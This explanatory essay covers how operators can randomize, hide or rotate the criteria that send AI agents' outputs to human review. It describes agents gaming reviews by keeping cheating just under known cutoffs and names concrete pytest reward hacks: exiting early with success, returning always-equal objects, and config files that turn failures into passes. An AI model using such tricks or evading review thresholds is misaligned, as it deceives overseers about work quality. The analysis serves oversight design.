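# Randomized, secret and shifting flag criteria as a deterrent to gaming AI review queues

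## How a known flagging rule is gamed, and three ways to make it harder to predict

A flagging rule determines which outcomes of AI agents go to human reviewers. Here, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a whole task by itself, such as repairing a program or checking a contract for security holes, and its outcome is the work it submits. An operator who runs thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they produce, so software scores each outcome for signs of cheating, and the rule uses those scores to fill a review queue for a small staff.

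If every outcome that scores above 80 goes to review, an agent that knows this can cheat in ways that score 79. Operators can respond by leaving the selection partly to chance, keeping the rule secret, or changing it from time to time. Each measure may become much less effective once agents have seen a few thousand outcomes. The evidence on this comes from tax offices, security patrols and laboratory experiments with people, as well as from AI.

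### How outcomes turn into rankings

Cheating on a task is worth more when the outcome also decides what work an agent gets next. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a marketplace for software agents that works this way. The result of each task, and how strictly it was verified, are recorded on a "reputation card" for that kind of work. A policy engine ranks agents by the relevant card before it assigns tasks and grants access to tools. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market with a similar loop, where an agent's public reputation comes from its scores on paid jobs and benchmarks. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes letting an agent's verified history determine the size of the model it runs on, its thinking budget and its permissions. In current personal-agent products, Su notes, users buy the tier and set the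 permissions, and the agent's record affects neither.

Smaller loops occur in experiments. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store past attempts and reuse the ones with good outcome scores. Every stored attempt that an agent consults during a task shares in that task's reward, so an attempt that contributed nothing can earn a good score just because the agent consulted it alongside useful ones. The paper calls this the memory-reward trap.

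Reward farming means raising an agent's score or ranking without doing the useful work the score is supposed to measure. Researchers more often call this "reward hacking". *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open model of the same name, defines reward hacking as obtaining or preserving reward without satisfying the underlying task. Honest mistakes do not count. The report also warns that developers who pick training examples by reward or pass rate may teach the exploits.

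Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give an example of farming in code. Their agents submit programs to pytest, a common testing tool. A wrong program can pass by ending the test run with a success signal before any failure registers, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or adding a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. The team trained four open models on the pass signal, with a description of these tricks in the prompt. The pass rate rose on pytest but stayed near zero under a stricter evaluator that blocks the tricks.

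They then tested whether this gets a model assigned more work. An orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks, chose among four coders for each task and could see their earlier submissions and pass records. One coder was a trained reward hacker. In a control run, a clean version of the same model replaced it under the same name. Several orchestrators picked the hacker more often than the clean version, although their instructions were to get tasks solved correctly at low cost.

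An agent can do all of this without plotting. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive toward some behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Agents have an incentive to farm in much the same sense, because training, stored memories or the allocation of tasks will favour those that do.

### A queue with 200 places

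Thorough checking is expensive. Chishti and colleagues rank verification methods from static analysis, through automated tests, to adversarial expert review, and only the least expensive methods scale. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes systems with millions of interactions a day, too many for any human staff to follow. Public benefits offices have the same difficulty, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) starts from the idea that AI should flag a limited number of claims for people to audit.

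In a made-up example, an operator receives 10,000 outcomes a day and has staff to review 200. Scoring software puts 1,000 of the outcomes in a suspicious class and the rest in an ordinary class. Large farming tricks fall in the suspicious class and gain an agent 4 ranking points. Only small tricks pass for normal work, and they gain 0.4 points in the ordinary class. Honest work gains nothing. An agent caught farming loses the gain and another 36 points. Reviewers always recognize farming in the outcomes they review.

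Let *g* be the gain from farming and *p* the review rate, meaning the probability that reviewers look at an outcome of that kind. With probability 1 − *p* nobody looks and the agent keeps *g*. With probability *p* it ends up at −36. The expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\,g - 36\,p = g - p\,(g+36),$$

which turns negative, so that farming stops paying, once

$$p > \frac{g}{g+36}.$$

The threshold is 4/40, or 10%, for suspicious outcomes and 0.4/36.4, or about 1.1%, for ordinary ones. At exactly the threshold the agent is indifferent, so the operator needs to go slightly above it.

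This is the logic of the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice that weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to AI models and arrive at a "deterrence margin" of

$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega,$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>M</sub>* are the rewards after an audit finds good or bad behaviour, and Ω is the extra that a model gets from misbehaving. Good behaviour pays when the margin is positive. Set Ω to *g* and the difference in rewards to *g* + 36, and the condition is the one above. Das and colleagues give an everyday case with the same kind of penalty: Virginia makes a driver who dodges a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, dodging a $4 toll stops paying once the state catches more than one dodger in 26.

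Two of the example's assumptions favor the operator. The first is that the 36-point loss lasts. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model agents that can abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new identity. They find that concern for reputation keeps these agents in line only if starting again is hard enough. Idowu and colleagues describe how easy it could be. A developer changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it under a new version number. If a restart wipes out all but 4 of the 36 points, the review rate needed to deter gaming on suspicious outcomes rises from 10% to 50%. If it wipes out all 36, only guaranteed review deters gaming.

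The calculation also makes the generous assumption that reviewers always recognize farming. If they recognized it only half the time, the required review rates would double, to 20% and 2.2%. Hu and colleagues tested AI verifiers on their coding agents' submissions, and the verifiers blocked most hacks. But most verifiers let more hacks through when they could see that a submission had passed its tests, and even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but they are unlikely to be perfect.

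### What a known cutoff leaves open

Suppose the operator uses all 200 reviews on the outcomes with the highest suspicion scores. These outcomes are all in the suspicious class, so the average review rate for that class is 20%, twice the rate the deterrence condition requires.

The average review rate does not deter agents that know where the line is, because the operator reviews everything above it and nothing below it. They can farm 800 suspicious outcomes and all 9,000 ordinary ones for 800 × 4 + 9,000 × 0.4 = 6,800 points a day at no risk. Agents above the line also have an incentive to tone down their tricks until they fall below it. If the line is a cutoff, a fixed score above which the operator flags everything, the queue then empties or fills with honest work that looks odd. If the operator instead flags the top 200 scores, the line drops as agents lower their scores. The operator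 always catches someone, but an agent that stays well below the line is safe. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, make a similar criticism of filters for poisoned training data, which encourage attackers to craft inputs that fall just under the detection threshold.

### Random, secret and shifting rules

A randomized rule sets review rates and leaves each selection to a chance draw. A secret rule is one whose criteria the operator withholds from the agents it judges. A shifting rule is one whose criteria the operator changes over time. People tend to run these together as "unpredictable", but they are separate choices, and an operator can make any of them without the others:

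| Rule | Chance draw | Withheld | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every score above 80, and say so | no | no | no |
| Review 2% of all outcomes by lot, and publish the odds | yes | no | no |
| Review every score above a figure that stays unpublished | no | yes | no |
| Announce a new cutoff on the first of each month | no | no | yes |
| Draw by lot at unpublished rates, with new rates every week | yes | yes | yes |

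The difference matters most when an agent learns the rule. An agent that knows everything about the public lottery still cannot predict whether its next outcome will be selected for review. But if an agent learns the unpublished cutoff, through a leak or from the outcomes it observes, the cutoff works no better than a published one, at least until the operator changes it. Proposals for AI oversight often combine these methods. Idowu and colleagues propose audits that start when a monitoring score crosses a threshold, plus random sampling so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. They also suggest rotating the overseers.

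The simplest lottery for the example gives each of the 10,000 outcomes the same 2% chance of review. That is enough to deter farming in the ordinary class, where the expected payoff is now 0.4 − 0.02 × 36.4, or about −0.33 points. In the suspicious class, farming still yields 4 − 0.02 × 40 = 3.2 points, four-fifths of what it would earn with no reviewers. The lottery assigns about 180 reviews to ordinary outcomes, more than they need, and only about 20 to suspicious ones, which is far too few. An uneven lottery can do better, and the theory of randomized rules addresses how best to divide the 200 reviews.

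### Less farming, not more flags

A flagging rule succeeds if it reduces farming. The number of flags is a poor measure of this, and the number of catches can mislead. If agents farm every suspicious outcome under the even 2% lottery, reviewers catch about 20 a day. They catch none under a rule that deters everyone, but they also catch none under a known cutoff that every farming agent evades.

A better measure is what Su calls the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false. In Su's simulation of long-running agents, a package of incentives that included verification cut it from 33% to 11.5%. Measuring it outside a simulation requires a check that does not depend on the flags. Hu and colleagues used their strict evaluator for this, which played no part in training. An operator without one could have reviewers examine a random sample of all outcomes. The size of the gains matters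 too. A rule that moves farming from the suspicious class to the ordinary one may leave the number of farmed outcomes unchanged, but it cuts the gain on each from 4 points to 0.4.

### Strategic classification and Stackelberg games

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. A player called Jury picks a classifier, such as one that approves or denies loans. A player called Contestant, who represents the applicants, sees the classifier and changes their features wherever approval is worth more than the money or effort the change takes. For example, some applicants hold several credit cards, which has no bearing on whether they will repay. Each applicant makes the change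 that takes the least money or effort and still works, so those who move cluster just past the cutoff. In the queue example, an agent whose trick would score above the cutoff will give up as many as 4 points to disguise it, because at a loss of 4 points honest work does equally well. Most of this literature assumes that the subjects know the classifier. Hardt and colleagues had already considered hiding it and judged that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because classifiers leak and outsiders can often learn them from the results.

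The contest between Jury and Contestant is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In the security version that Kim and colleagues describe, a defender with too few guards commits to a way of spreading them over several targets, and an attacker observes this and chooses where to strike. The defender may commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, such as the review rates of a lottery. Kim and colleagues propose using such games to divide scarce reviewers among fields like coding, medicine and law, though they have not tried it. They concede that real attackers seldom see the whole strategy, but they consider it cautious to assume that attackers do, because a rule that holds up against an attacker who knows part of it will probably hold up against one who knows less.

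Review deters misbehaviour better when the operator commits to its review rates. Agarwal and colleagues consider an auditor that has not committed and is rewarded for catching misbehaviour. Once the model behaves, audits use resources and earn the auditor nothing, so it audits less, and misbehaviour becomes worthwhile again. An operator that has committed keeps reviewing even when the reviewers find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes how an inspector might make this commitment believable, by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds outsiders can verify. The paper credits Michael Maschler with observing that an inspector who commits in this way can keep essentially the same odds as one who does not, and that the other side then obeys the law with certainty for as long as inspections remain.

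## Theory of randomized rules whose odds are public

An even lottery uses most of the 200 reviews where little is at stake, so the operator needs uneven odds. Security researchers have worked out how to set them, mostly for airports and patrols. Their solution depends on attackers knowing the odds and the defender sticking to them.

### Guards and targets

*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, describes the model behind patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport and on US flights. It is a Stackelberg game in which a defender with too few guards commits to a mixed strategy. For each target, the model specifies the defender's and the attacker's payoffs from an attack when a guard is present and when none is. These payoffs don't depend on where the other guards are, so the loss from an attack on an unguarded Terminal 1 is the same whether the guard was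 at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. A huge number of possible rosters therefore reduces to one number per target, the coverage probability *c* that a guard is there.

In the chapter's example, the attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. The defender loses 20 if no guard is there and gains 5 if one is. On average, an attack is worth

$$30(1-c) - 10c = 30 - 40c$$

to the attacker. The attacker knows the coverage probabilities, though not where the guards will be on the day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender chooses the probabilities with this reply in mind.

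With a made-up second target, the attacker gains 10 if there is no guard and loses 10 if there is one. The defender has a single guard to divide between the two targets.

| Guard's time at targets 1 and 2 | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Attacker's best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even: 1/2 and 1/2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| In proportion to value: 3/4 and 1/4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Best: 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

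At the best split, both targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and moving the guard's time either way would make one of them more attractive. The valuable target still gets more cover, and how much more depends on what the attacker gains there and how much a guard reduces that gain. The even split doesn't account for the difference between the targets. The proportional split does, but it leaves the attacker better off switching to target 2. To make both attacks unprofitable, the defender would need coverage of 3/4 and 1/2, which adds up to one and a quarter guards.

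The assumption that attackers know the odds comes from patrols, which people can watch. Ordóñez and colleagues argue that criminals can eventually estimate the chance of meeting police in a given area. A defender who sends patrols wherever the last attacks happened, rather than randomizing them, will always lag behind the attackers. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker who can see the odds doesn't need to know the defender's aims, whereas one who can't has to infer the odds from those aims, which is harder to believe of a real attacker.

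Committing to a fixed plan would be a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to "rock" loses every time, but committing to equal odds leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Software should make the draw, since people who try to make up random schedules tend to fall into patterns.

### Dividing the 200 reviews

In the queue, the suspicious and ordinary classes correspond to the patrol model's targets, and the review rate corresponds to coverage. Unlike in the patrol model, an agent can always do honest work for a payoff of 0, so the operator only has to push the payoff from farming below 0. But agents can also farm thousands of outcomes in both classes on the same day, so the operator must do this in each class, not just make the two equally attractive.

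The deterrence thresholds were 10% for suspicious outcomes and about 1.1% for ordinary ones. For 1,000 suspicious outcomes and 9,000 ordinary ones, this comes to

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{40} + 9{,}000 \times \frac{0.4}{36.4} \approx 100 + 98.9 = 198.9 \text{ reviews}.$$

The operator can review 200 outcomes. It randomly picks 101 suspicious ones, a rate of 10.1%, and 99 ordinary ones, a rate of 1.1%. At these rates, a large trick has an expected payoff of 4 − 0.101 × 40 = −0.04 points, and a small one has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.011 × 36.4 = −0.0004. Agents therefore lose points on average by farming in either class, even if the operator publishes both rates. With the same staff, the known cutoff let agents farm 6,800 points a day.

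Each suspicious outcome is about nine times as likely to go to review as an ordinary one, which roughly matches the tenfold difference in gains. The ordinary class still takes half of the reviewers' time because it has so many outcomes.

This solution leaves almost no margin for error. If a large trick gained 4.1 points instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 10.2%, and agents could profitably farm all 1,000 suspicious outcomes. They would gain only about 0.05 points on each, but the operator would receive 1,000 worthless outcomes a day. The failure is less abrupt when agents differ. Suppose a tenth of the suspicious outcomes come from agents that gain 5 points from a large trick. Deterring them too would take 122 reviews of suspicious outcomes, which would leave too few for the ordinary class, so the operator does better to let them farm. Ordóñez and colleagues handle such differences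 with a version of the game in which the defender does not know which of several types of attacker it faces and weighs each by its probability.

Imperfect reviewers do more damage. If they recognize only half of the farming they see, the thresholds double to 20% and 2.2%, and the operator must review about 398 outcomes a day to meet both. With 200 reviews, it can protect only one class. If it spends all 200 on suspicious outcomes, farming there earns no more points than honest work, but agents can farm the entire ordinary class for 3,600 points a day. If it protects the ordinary class instead, agents can gain nearly 4,000 points from the suspicious one. If it spreads the reviews so thinly that neither class reaches its threshold, agents will farm all 10,000 outcomes.

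### A slope instead of a cutoff

The two-class solution takes the classes as fixed. In practice an agent can often shade its work until the suspicion score comes down, and the review rate then has to allow for agents that move. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study this for a classifier that accepts or rejects people by a single number, such as a test score. A randomized classifier gives each value *x* an acceptance probability *f*(*x*). Moving from *x* to *x*′ costs *c*(*x*, *x*′), in units where certain acceptance is worth 1. Nobody moves if, for every pair of values,

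$$f(x') - f(x) \le c(x, x').$$

In their example, values run from 1 to 100, and people are qualified from 50 upward. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, each step up subtracts 1/3, and steps down subtract nothing. With a cutoff at 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 climb to it and get in. A cutoff at 52 stops this, because someone at 49 would lose 1 by climbing, which is all that acceptance is worth. But qualified people at 50 and 51 now have to climb too, and they lose 2/3 and 1/3 for an acceptance they deserved anyway.

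Under a gradual rule, the chance of acceptance can rise by at most a third per step. Suppose the rule rejects everyone up to 48, accepts a third of those at 49 and two-thirds at 50, and accepts everyone from 51 up. The extra chance from moving up a step then exactly offsets the effort, so people stay where they are. With one person at each value, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Expected errors | Effort by qualified people | Sum |
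| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff at 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cutoff at 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual, from 49 to 51 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The gradual rule has the lowest sum, although the cutoff at 52 is more accurate. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus the effort of qualified people. They prove that some rule under which nobody moves is always among the most efficient, provided that moving down takes no effort and a detour never takes less effort than the direct move. Their proof replaces any given rule with one that gives each person, without moving, the acceptance probability they could have reached by moving, minus the effort of getting there. Unqualified people are then accepted no more often than before. Qualified people may lose some chance of acceptance, but never more than they save in effort. The theorem fails if effort counts for less than errors do. In the table, the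 cutoff at 52 has the lowest weighted sum when a unit of effort counts for less than two-thirds of an error.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when the cutoff can't be raised any further. In Braverman and Garg's example, half of the people score 1 and half score 2. Only those who start at 2 are qualified, and moving up costs 0.5. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because it ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. If it accepts only 2s, all the 1s move up. A rule that accepts every 2 and half of the 1s removes the reason to move and is right 75% of the time. Braverman and Garg compare this to judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study, where no cutoff works once books are cheap enough for anyone to fill the shelves.

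For the queue, this limits how steeply the review rate can rise with the suspicion score. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 ranking points by toning down a large trick enough to lower its score by one point, and saves 40 ranking points by escaping a review. The review rate can then rise by at most 0.1/40, or 0.25 percentage points, per point of score, so the increase from 1.1% to 10.1% must be spread over at least 36 points. If the rate rose faster, agents would start to disguise their work, and the operator would learn less from the scores.

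### Tossing a coin between two detectors

Braverman and Garg's results cover a single feature. Geary and Gouk (2025) drop that restriction in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. Their classifier is a lottery over ordinary classifiers, with a fresh draw for every decision, and agents respond to the odds. The best lottery never does worse than the best single classifier, because a lottery may put all its weight on that classifier. They prove that it does strictly better if even the best single classifier makes some errors once agents have responded to it, and if there are two equally good classifiers for which no response is a best response to both.

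A pair of farming detectors could meet these conditions. Suppose one looks for edits to test files and the other for suspiciously short running times. A large trick gains the agent 4 points, and hiding it from either detector loses 3. An agent facing one known detector hides the trick and keeps 1 point. If the operator instead tosses a coin to choose the detector after the agent submits each outcome, hiding from both loses 6 points, more than the trick gains. Hiding from only one leaves an even chance that the other is chosen and sends the trick to review. Geary and Gouk expect such pairs wherever the available features reveal overlapping information, because different classifiers can then rely on different features.

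Their proof assumes that the response agents like best is also the one that causes the classifier the most errors. This assumption fits farming better than loans. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) note in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that gaming hurts a classifier only when the people who game it should fail. A creditworthy applicant whom the classifier would wrongly reject corrects its mistake by gaming it.

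Learning theory has a less favorable result. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) consider a learner who does not know the right rule and must find it while an adversary chooses which agents turn up. If agents respond to the published odds before the rule is drawn, the adversary can force the learner into far more mistakes than the best fixed rule would make. When moves are free and each agent can reach up to Δ other positions, the learner may make Δ/2 times as many mistakes as that rule, so the gap keeps growing with the number of agents. If the learner instead draws a rule and shows it to each agent before the agent responds, the excess mistakes per agent shrink toward zero. Ahmadi and colleagues call this surprising because agents know more in the second case.

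Hutton and colleagues have since brought the excess under the second arrangement down to the best rate possible when nobody games the rules. Some of their algorithms occasionally announce a rule that accepts everyone. This removes any reason for disguise, so the learner observes people's true features and can discard candidate rules that would have misjudged them. They also find that when some candidate rule is perfect, randomness reduces mistakes in short runs, but over long runs it cannot beat the known lower limit on mistakes for learners that don't randomize.

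These results do not count against a review lottery. If an operator drew the day's reviews in the morning and told agents who was on the list, it would invite everyone else to farm. The learner in these papers also finds out whether each decision was right, while the operator finds out only about outcomes that people review. The results matter for an operator that is still learning what farming looks like, because agents that respond to odds make its data harder to learn from.

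### The temptation to stop reviewing

If the 101 and 99 reviews work, the operator will be as tempted to cut back on them as the uncommitted auditor that Agarwal and colleagues describe. A small game from Korzhyk and colleagues has the same structure. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell lists their payoffs, the leader's first.

| | Column c | Column d |
| --- | --- | --- |
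| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a always gives the leader one point more than row b. A leader who cannot commit will therefore play a, the follower will answer with c, and the leader will get 1. If the leader commits to a coin toss between the rows, the follower does equally well with either column. If the follower then picks d, or the leader makes b slightly more likely to ensure that it does, the leader averages about 2.5. The leader must keep playing b about half the time to get this average, even though a would give a higher score each time. Row b corresponds to reviewing honest agents, which the operator must likewise keep doing even though skipping each of those reviews would be better for the operator at the time.

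Inspectors face this problem in a sharper form. They prefer to visit only those who violate, while the other side prefers to comply only when a visit is coming, so no fixed plan is stable. *Recursive Inspection Games* gives a formula for the odds when an inspector has a limited number of visits over a longer period. For example, if there are two days and one visit, and the other side gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one, the formula puts the visit on the first day with probability 1/3. Violating that day then yields 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting yields the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the visit has already been used and a violation on the second day will go undetected. If the two sides' payoffs are exact opposites and the inspector has not committed, the other side violates on the first day with probability 1/3. By committing, the inspector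 can get the other side to comply that day, but it will still violate on the second day if it has seen the only visit take place.

The operator should therefore draw only after the day's submissions have closed. If agents could watch reviewers pick outcomes one by one, everything submitted after the 200th review would escape review.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version of the problem for classifiers. Whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, it is unstable, because once people have responded to it, whoever runs it could improve accuracy further by switching to another rule. In the example with two values, everyone keeps their true value because half of the 1s get in. Whoever runs the classifier could then reject all the 1s and be right every time. People who expect this will move up to 2, and accuracy will fall back to 50%. Competition makes the problem worse.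 A single college has little effect on how much applicants prepare for tests, so it gains little by keeping a lottery that benefits all colleges. A marketplace that shares its agents with many others would have the same reason to do fewer reviews.

Braverman and Garg's remedy is to make the features noisy and keep the rule fixed. Suppose a person at 2 always shows up as a 2, but a person at 1 shows up as a 2 half the time. The classifier accepts everyone who looks like a 2. People at 1 already get in half the time. Moving up would gain them only 0.5, which equals the cost of moving, so they stay. Accuracy is again 75%, but without a lottery. The rule is also stable, because two-thirds of those who look like a 2 are qualified and nobody who looks like a 1 is. Braverman and Garg think institutions will find it easier to restrict the information they receive than to ignore information they already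 have.

An operator could copy this by letting its scoring software see only a random part of each agent's work log. That would help if the operator might otherwise sharpen its rule after agents have stopped disguising their work. But the operator would still be tempted to cut reviews to save on reviewers' wages, a problem that does not arise in Braverman and Garg's model because classifying people there is free. To counter that temptation, the operator needs something like verifiable odds, or a contract that fixes the number of reviews regardless of what reviewers find.

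### If agents cannot see the odds

Some agents may never learn the review rates, just as attackers in the physical world may not know the odds when officers are undercover. A defender who plans for an attacker with full knowledge might then be using the wrong odds. The alternative is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side sees the other's strategy and each does as well as it can given what the other does. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in an important class of security games, any strategy that is optimal against an attacker who sees the odds is also a Nash strategy, so the defender need not choose between the two.

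Their result requires a single attacker who strikes one target. It also requires that a guard who can cover a set of targets can cover any smaller part of that set. Under these conditions, both solutions minimize what the attacker can gain, as the best split did in the example with two targets. The strategy also remains an equilibrium when the defender does not know the probability that the attacker is watching.

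The equivalence can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. The defender loses 11 points if target 1 is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other targets, the loss is 3 points unguarded and none guarded. If the attacker sees the odds, the guard should spend two-thirds of the time at target 1 to steer the attacks elsewhere. If the attacker cannot see them, guarding target 1 does not deter an attack there and reduces the loss by only 1 point, so the guard should never be there. In simulations with 1,000 random games for each setting, the two solutions differed in fewer than 6% of games with a single attack, even when guards were inflexible. They differed far more often with two or three attacks.

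A review queue faces thousands of attempts at once, so the theorem does not cover it. This does no harm when 200 perfect reviews deter everyone and the staff are there anyway, because the operator gains nothing by moving them. The 101 and 99 remain a sound choice whether or not agents can see them. With half-blind reviewers, however, the operator put all 200 reviews on suspicious outcomes and left the ordinary class open, so its reviewers see only honest work while agents farm 9,000 other outcomes. If agents could not see the odds, the operator would do better to move reviewers to where the farming is, but once agents expected that, they would go back to large tricks. An operator with too few reviews therefore has a reason to make its odds public and believable, since the odds steer agents only if the agents know them.

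### Identical work, different treatment

Under a lottery, two agents can submit identical work and only one goes to review. Braverman and Garg consider this a main obstacle to randomized classifiers, because the law may require that applicants with identical features get identical outcomes. Geary and Gouk also expect regulation to limit the use of these classifiers in some areas, and they suggest rethinking the rules. However, agents with identical work face identical odds, and being reviewed is less serious than being refused a loan.

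Fixed cutoffs can also be unfair. Braverman and Garg work through a case with two groups that are equally qualified but differ in how easily they can change their features. The single cutoff with the best overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whichever group finds gaming easier, because it lies closer to the cutoff that suits the larger group. When there is enough noise that changing features isn't worthwhile for anyone in either group, the best cutoff is equally accurate for both.

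The lottery is harder to defend when reviewers make mistakes about honest work. If they wrongly condemned one in 100 of the honest outcomes they reviewed, at the usual loss of 36 points each, an honest agent in the ordinary class would lose an average of 0.004 points per outcome. A small trick in that class loses an average of only 0.0004, so farming would score better than honesty unless the operator added a 201st review.

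## Theory of secret and shifting rules

The review lottery deters farming even when agents know the odds, but it uses almost all of the 200 reviews. An operator might prefer to keep a simple cutoff and hide it. Agents then have to act on an estimate of the cutoff, which will usually be slightly wrong however quickly they form it. These small errors can hurt the operator more than they help.

### The price of opacity

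Suppose the operator gives each outcome a single suspicion score and flags everything above a cutoff. Honest outcomes score up to 80, farmed ones score higher, and there are 50 outcomes for every point on the scale. Agents can tone down any outcome to lower its score, and they find reductions of up to 20 points worthwhile. Honest agents do it too, because a review delays their ranking points and sometimes ends in a wrong verdict.

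If the operator publishes a cutoff of 80, all 1,000 farmed outcomes between 80 and 100 drop to 80 and escape. The operator can prevent this by publishing a cutoff of 60 instead. Farmed outcomes are then too high to drop to the cutoff, while honest ones between 60 and 80 drop to 60 and pass. This rule makes no errors as long as agents know the cutoff.

Now suppose the operator keeps the cutoff of 60 secret and agents guess 62. They leave honest outcomes between 60 and 62 alone, since these look safe, and tone down those between 62 and 80 to exactly 62. The operator flags them all, so a 2-point error sends 1,000 honest outcomes to a queue with room for 200. If agents guess 58 instead, they tone down most honest outcomes more than they need to, but these pass. Only the 100 between 78 and 80 go to review, because their agents think they can't lower them to the cutoff.

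Ghalme and colleagues define these effects for any rule. Let *f* be the true rule, $\hat f$ the agents' estimate of it, and *h*(*x*) the correct verdict on an agent that starts at *x*. The agent moves to $\Delta_{\hat f}(x)$, which would be its best position if $\hat f$ were the rule. The operator's error rate is then

$$\operatorname{err}(f,\hat f)=\Pr\{f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\neq h(x)\},$$

and the price of opacity is $\operatorname{err}(f,\hat f)-\operatorname{err}(f,f)$, the extra error that arises because agents respond to an estimate and not to the rule itself. The disagreement set contains the agents that *f* and $\hat f$ would judge differently if nobody moved. The enlargement set contains those whose final verdict changes because they relied on the estimate.

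| Agents' guess (true cutoff 60) | Disagreement set | Enlargement set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 | 100 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 | 100 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes |

The enlargement set can be so much larger because agents that respond to a cutoff gather right beside it, where a slightly wrong estimate gives the wrong answer.

Every agent in the enlargement set would have passed under a published rule but fails under the secret one. An agent that knows the rule passes whenever passing is worth the effort, so a wrong estimate can only turn a pass into a fail. Whether this helps the operator depends on which agents fail. Suppose the operator keeps its original, uncorrected cutoff of 80 secret. If agents guess 82, all 1,000 farmed outcomes between 80 and 100 stay above 80 and go to review, whereas a published cutoff would have missed them all. The price of opacity is then negative,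 meaning that secrecy helps the operator. If agents are more cautious and guess 78, secrecy catches only the 100 farmed outcomes between 98 and 100.

Secrecy can't correct more errors than the published rule would have made, so it can't help an operator whose published rule would make none. Ghalme and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set holds more than twice as many agents as the published rule would misjudge, because most of the verdicts that secrecy changes must then be new mistakes. In one of their simulations, with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, the price stays clearly negative even as agents' estimates improve.

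Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another, to estimate how much accuracy a lender might lose by keeping its rule secret. They simulated applicants who each saw a sample of the lender's decisions, estimated its rule, and adjusted six features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. The lender used a rule that Hardt and colleagues had designed to withstand gaming. When applicants knew this rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier facing people who never game, which got 84% right. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied loans they would have received if the rule had been published. With 4,096 decisions per applicant, accuracy was still about 4 points lower. At about 1,000 decisions,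 most applicants moved in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the approval threshold.

Applicants with few or unrepresentative contacts did badly. Ghalme and colleagues describe one woman in Prosper's social network who would have received a loan if she had not changed her application. The lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused.

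These losses arise because the lender doesn't know what applicants believe. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the lender could predict applicants' estimates, it could learn a good rule in much the usual way. In the queue, an operator that was sure agents would guess 2 points too high could set the cutoff at 80 and make no errors.

A refused loan is also more final than a flag, since a good reviewer clears honest work. In a review queue, opacity therefore does harm mainly by wasting reviewers' time, which matters because it leaves less time for farmed outcomes. If the queue has 200 places, adding 1,000 honest outcomes to a pool of 1,000 farmed ones cuts the review rate for farmed outcomes from 20% to 10%.

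### Telling agents part of the rule

An operator can also give agents true but incomplete information about the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that announces a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. Agents start with beliefs about how likely each rule is. They discard the rules that the announcement excludes, then choose a move by weighing their chance of passing against the effort required.

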